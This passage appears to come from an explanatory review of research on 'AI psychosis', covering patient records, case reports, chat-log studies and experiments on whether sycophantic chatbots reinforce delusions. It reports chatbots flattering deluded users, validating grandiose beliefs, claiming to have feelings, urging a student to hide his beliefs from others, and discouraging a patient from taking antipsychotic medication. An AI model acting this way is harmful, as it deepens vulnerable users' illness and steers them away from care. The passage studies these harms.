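Feeling understood is unlikely to turn an odd idea into a delusion by itself, however. Good therapists also make patients feel understood, and Carlbring and Andersson describe psychological treatment as a balance of support and gentle confrontation. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that contradicting a delusion often does not work. According to research that Augustin and colleagues cite, clinicians dealing with a crisis mostly ask what the patient believes and how it affects them, and only sometimes question whether it is true. A fair test of Østergaard's hypothesis would therefore compare an agreeing chatbot with one that responds as these clinicians do, as well as with one that argues.

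### Is a chatbot different from a radio?

Another objection is that people have long had delusions about radio and television, yet nobody concludes that television causes schizophrenia. Carlbring and Andersson accept much of this and regard "AI psychosis" as a modern presentation of a familiar illness, but they add that books and films do not converse. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, similarly single out a chatbot's constant availability, emotional mirroring, and continuous feedback in response to what the user does.

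This reply rebuts the claim that a chatbot can only be the subject of a delusion, because the loop depends on something that responds to the user's last idea. But it doesn't show that chatbots actually strengthen delusions, only that they could do so in a way that television could not.

Mehta and colleagues looked for signs of this in the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They compared two statistical models, one in which delusional messages from each side made later ones from the other more likely, and one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. The first model fitted the logs much better. Users influenced the chatbot more strongly than it influenced them, but their influence faded faster. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence on what it wrote, and once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so without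 much prompting.

The influence of a single chatbot message on the user halved in less than one turn, though, so the model is better evidence of what people typed next than of what they believed a week later. Most participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Since nobody controlled what the chatbots wrote, both sides of the conversation could have been driven by something else, such as the user's mood worsening over a sleepless night.

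Illness may also come before the heavy use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that already vulnerable people are drawn into intensive chatbot use, which then makes their condition worse. Someone entering a manic episode, for example, may turn to a chatbot because they want to talk at all hours. In that case the loop could still be real and harmful, but the hours of conversation would be partly a symptom of the illness.

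## What patient records, case reports and experiments show

Østergaard is personally "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, and in 2025 he proposed three kinds of research to test this view. According to Aarhus University, he wants clinicians to write up cases they have examined themselves and researchers to interview patients about how their delusions developed. He also wants experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they talk to a chatbot. He had little existing research to build on. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from 2026, covers seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them purely conceptual.

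Better evidence has appeared since. Some studies measure what chatbots write, others what users come to believe, and others who falls ill, whereas Østergaard's hypothesis links all three.

### Patient records

Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. Of more than 10 million clinical notes, 181 contained "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or one of 20 misspellings. These notes concerned 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The main problem was delusions for 11 of the 38, suicidality or self-harm for six, and an eating disorder for five. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to learn about their illness or to feel less lonely.

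Thirty-eight out of 53,974 is 0.07 per cent, but this figure does not measure how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or "the AI". Østergaard told Aarhus University that the study had found only "the tip of the iceberg", although he thinks growing awareness among staff explains part of the rise in such notes over time.

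The study could also have overcounted, because the researchers included every patient for whom harm was possible, even those for whom a chatbot was merely the subject of a delusion. The notes cannot show whether chatbots caused any harm, since nobody knows how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, and kept only those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They found 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

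Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (61 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29 per cent of patients who only had delusions about AI and 18 per cent of the neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness.

Other explanations are possible. According to earlier research cited in the scoping review, people in a first episode often ask search engines about their delusional experiences, and they may now ask chatbots instead. Clinicians may also look harder for a trigger when a patient has never been psychotic before, which would make them more likely to record chatbot use in the notes.

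Patients with a first episode of psychosis may have been mentally ill before. Sixteen of the 28 had already been in a psychiatric hospital, and 24 had been treated as outpatients. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and was only the focus of the delusions in six. They found only three cases in which it seemed to have brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person.

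Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits what OpenAI has admitted about that model's sycophancy. But that period covers more than half of the months they searched, and chatbot use was growing throughout. It also includes about eight months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. ChatGPT is named in the records of only 15 of the 28 cases.

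### Case reports

The case report that Østergaard co-wrote in August 2026 gives a much clearer order of events. The patient, the Danish man with delusions about US tariffs, was a master's student in his twenties. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not use drugs. About three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment, and he later said that "it felt as though it knew me."

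He began writing to ChatGPT much more. Over about four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret "resistance movement" with roots in the beginning of the universe, and that it could protect Europe from the tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT validated these ideas, connected them to world events and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament until the security service asked him to leave. After he contacted several politicians, his family took him to hospital, where he kept writing to ChatGPT, which continued to confirm his beliefs.

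He had friends, a girlfriend and a close family, so he was not isolated in the usual sense. Østergaard's theory requires only that nobody corrects the belief, and ChatGPT's advice to keep quiet made correction less likely.

The case has two strengths as evidence. The treating psychiatrist, who is the report's first author, read the full chat log, so the account of what ChatGPT wrote does not depend on the patient's memory. The man also uploaded his diary about a month before his family first noticed a change in him, although giving a chatbot 200 pages of private writing could have been an early sign of illness.

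He was also under heavy stress. He had a thesis to finish, a close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and an injured foot kept him from exercising. This stress might have triggered a manic episode without a chatbot. The man is convinced that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and Østergaard and the psychiatrist "fully agree", though they acknowledge that nobody can know. The case came to light because the man read a newspaper article about chatbot delusions about six months after leaving hospital and contacted the journalist, so he was not a typical user.

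The case only partly fits Østergaard's account of mania. The man generally slept about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch, which is evidence against lost sleep as the route to his illness, though his family recalled that he slept less than usual at the start. He had no heightened sexual interest either. Of the other routes Østergaard proposed, a boost to self-esteem has the most support from the log, in which ChatGPT told the man how important he was.

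Sleep loss is a much more likely cause in an earlier case. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She was taking a prescribed stimulant and had gone 36 hours without sleep while on call, then stayed up another night with the chatbot. GPT-4o warned her that it could not replace her brother, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. She was in a psychiatric hospital hours later.

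She recovered on antipsychotic medication, but three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped it and restarted the stimulant, she lost sleep while travelling and relapsed. ChatGPT was by then running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this relapse supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental, but they conclude from the logs of her first episode that it had helped her delusions to form. The relapse doesn't rule this out, since a second episode may need less provocation than a first.

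A chatbot can also do harm in an illness it did not cause. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin consider drugs the more likely cause of their patient's mania, which followed a large dose of psilocybin along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. But in the emergency department, the man refused an antipsychotic and cited ChatGPT's advice as one reason. The transcript shows that ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking it.

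### What chatbots write to deluded users

The chat logs that Mehta and colleagues modelled also show what chatbots write to people who are having delusions. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to label 391,562 messages in these 19 people's logs for 28 features. They report signs of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages in one part of the paper and more than 80 per cent in another. In 37.5 per cent of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In all but one of the logs, it claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient, and every user treated it as sentient at some point. These findings fit both Østergaard's 2023 worry about lifelike replies and his later worry about agreement.

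The 70 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Moore and colleagues counted summaries of what the user had just said as sycophantic, though good therapists summarise too, and such summaries appeared in 36 per cent of the chatbots' messages. The researchers also left out logs that showed no signs of delusions, so they cannot say whether these 19 people encountered more sycophancy than anyone else. The labels are rough as well, since Mehta and colleagues report that human readers disagreed with the software on about a third of the user messages it had labelled delusional.

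The study measures what chatbots wrote and, less reliably, what users believed. It does not measure illness, because the researchers had no official diagnoses. Moore and colleagues say that interviews with many of the same people support what they found in the logs. These interviews are a start on Østergaard's second kind of research, though he had proposed interviewing patients.

Shen and colleagues published a more controlled test of chatbots' replies in JAMA Psychiatry in March 2026. According to the psychiatrist David Gratzer in *From the Editor*, they wrote 79 messages that reflected symptoms of psychosis and 79 ordinary ones of similar length and style. They sent each message once to three versions of ChatGPT, and clinicians rated how appropriate the replies were. In one message, the writer claimed that a "cosmic council" had appointed them to guide humanity. ChatGPT called this "an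 incredible—and profound—calling" and offered a list of priorities.

The odds of a worse rating were about 26 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones with the free version of ChatGPT, and about 8.5 times as high with the paid version of GPT-5. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, treats the first figure as a difference in likelihood, which overstates the difference. If ChatGPT answered one in ten ordinary messages badly, for instance, odds 26 times as high would mean it answered about three-quarters of psychotic ones badly, or roughly seven times as many. Ordinary messages are also much easier to answer well. Comparing ChatGPT's replies with a friend's or a family doctor's would have shown more clearly how bad they were.

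Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they found no statistical difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. This result could be consistent with OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 is much less sycophantic, because the two tests measure different things. In Jutla's view, a good reply should avoid reinforcing the delusion, recognise a crisis and suggest where to get help. A chatbot could therefore get a poor rating without agreeing with the user. The researchers' test was also too small to rule out a modest improvement.

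The test measures only a chatbot's reply to a single message. Jutla thinks it may underestimate the problem, because many of the reported cases involved very long conversations, in which chatbots tend to perform worse.

### Experiments on belief

Randomised experiments can show whether a chatbot's agreement changes what people believe. Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned a chatbot to each participant in their number puzzle, so existing beliefs could not explain the differences between groups.

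Batista and Griffiths also tested a chatbot told to choose numbers that contradicted each participant's guess. Only 14.1 per cent of the people who used it found the rule, which was not significantly more than when the chatbot confirmed their guesses and about half as many as with random numbers. This complicates the idea that a chatbot should simply disagree more. With random numbers, 16.1 per cent of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the comparison of confidence is less reliable than random assignment would otherwise make it.

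Batista and Griffiths also describe two earlier experiments on matters people care about more than number rules. Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards, which at least faintly resembles grandiosity. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up. In both experiments, users trusted or liked the sycophantic version more.

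These experiments are the best evidence that a chatbot's agreement affects belief, but none of them measured illness.

Mehta and colleagues argue that the decisive experiment, which would vary how a chatbot responds to people at risk of delusions, would be unethical. This objection is strong if the experiment makes a chatbot more sycophantic, but much weaker if it makes one less so. Researchers could recruit patients who already use chatbots and give half of them a version that is less inclined to agree, while the rest keep their usual one. If Østergaard is right, delusions should ease or appear less often in the patients given the less agreeable version.

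### Did the illness come first?

In some patients the illness clearly came before the heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. His doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication. After six weeks of treatment with little improvement, his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

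If many cases are like this, doctors will see a strong association between chatbots and psychosis even if chatbots have never caused a case. The 18 Vanderbilt patients whose existing symptoms a chatbot seemed to amplify may well have turned to it because they were already unwell. It could still have made them worse, but the records cannot show how much. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of patients' use of language models, goes further, saying that such evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

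Chat logs with reliable dates would help, particularly if researchers could compare them with medical records. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, psychiatrists there and scientists at Stanford are planning such a study. If delusional messages regularly appeared only after weeks of the chatbot agreeing with the user, it would be harder to argue that the illness came first.

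Researchers also disagree about whether a chatbot can start psychosis in someone who was not already vulnerable. Østergaard and his co-author think their case supports the idea that it can. In the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis*, the head of the university's psychiatry department describes a more familiar pattern, in which a drug, a break-up or a bereavement sets off psychosis in someone already vulnerable. He suspects that chatbots could be another such trigger.

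Pierre and colleagues warn that apparently healthy people may have risk factors that only a careful history would reveal, such as mild undiagnosed mood symptoms, cannabis or caffeine use, or an interest in the paranormal. The Danish man's doctors took a history and found no risk factor except stress. But he was in his twenties, when bipolar disorder often first appears, and they had followed him for only seven months. If he has another manic episode years from now without using a chatbot, the first will look more like the start of an illness he would have developed anyway.

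The dispute is partly about what "vulnerable" means. Anyone who becomes psychotic was in some sense capable of it, so doctors can always call a patient vulnerable in hindsight. The more important question is whether that person would have stayed well without the chatbot. A break-up can cause a breakdown even though most people get through one.

### His advice to patients and clinicians

Østergaard thinks patients should be cautious without waiting for proof that chatbots are harmful. In his 2025 editorial on mania, *Chatbots and delusions*, he advises people to be very careful with chatbots if they know they are vulnerable to psychotic or bipolar disorder because of their own illness or a family history of severe mental illness. He wants psychiatric services to teach this to patients and their relatives. In 2026 he told Aarhus University that chatbots are "risky" for people with a severe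 mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

Using a chatbot less is sensible for a person who has already been psychotic, since a relapse is serious and most people would lose little by it. Some patients would probably lose more, since 32 in Østergaard's own study seemed to use chatbots constructively. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell more among people given a therapy chatbot than among those on a waiting list. Østergaard is "not impressed" by the trials so far and wants chatbots to face the same scrutiny as any other treatment.

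Østergaard also advises clinicians to discuss chatbot use with their patients. This is useful whatever the cause of the illness, because a chatbot may be advising the patient against treatment. Shah and Morrin's patient had a care plan that specified "no ChatGPT", and he agreed to keep to it after he went home. He also took part in therapy and stayed off psychedelic drugs, so it is impossible to tell what the restriction contributed to his recovery.

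The Danish student would have had no reason to follow Østergaard's advice to vulnerable people, because he did not know he was vulnerable. A clinician's question might have helped him more. When he arrived at the hospital, he mentioned that some of his ideas had come up in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody asked him about them. His psychiatrist read the log only months later, after the student had contacted the journalist, and the log settled his diagnosis as mania.
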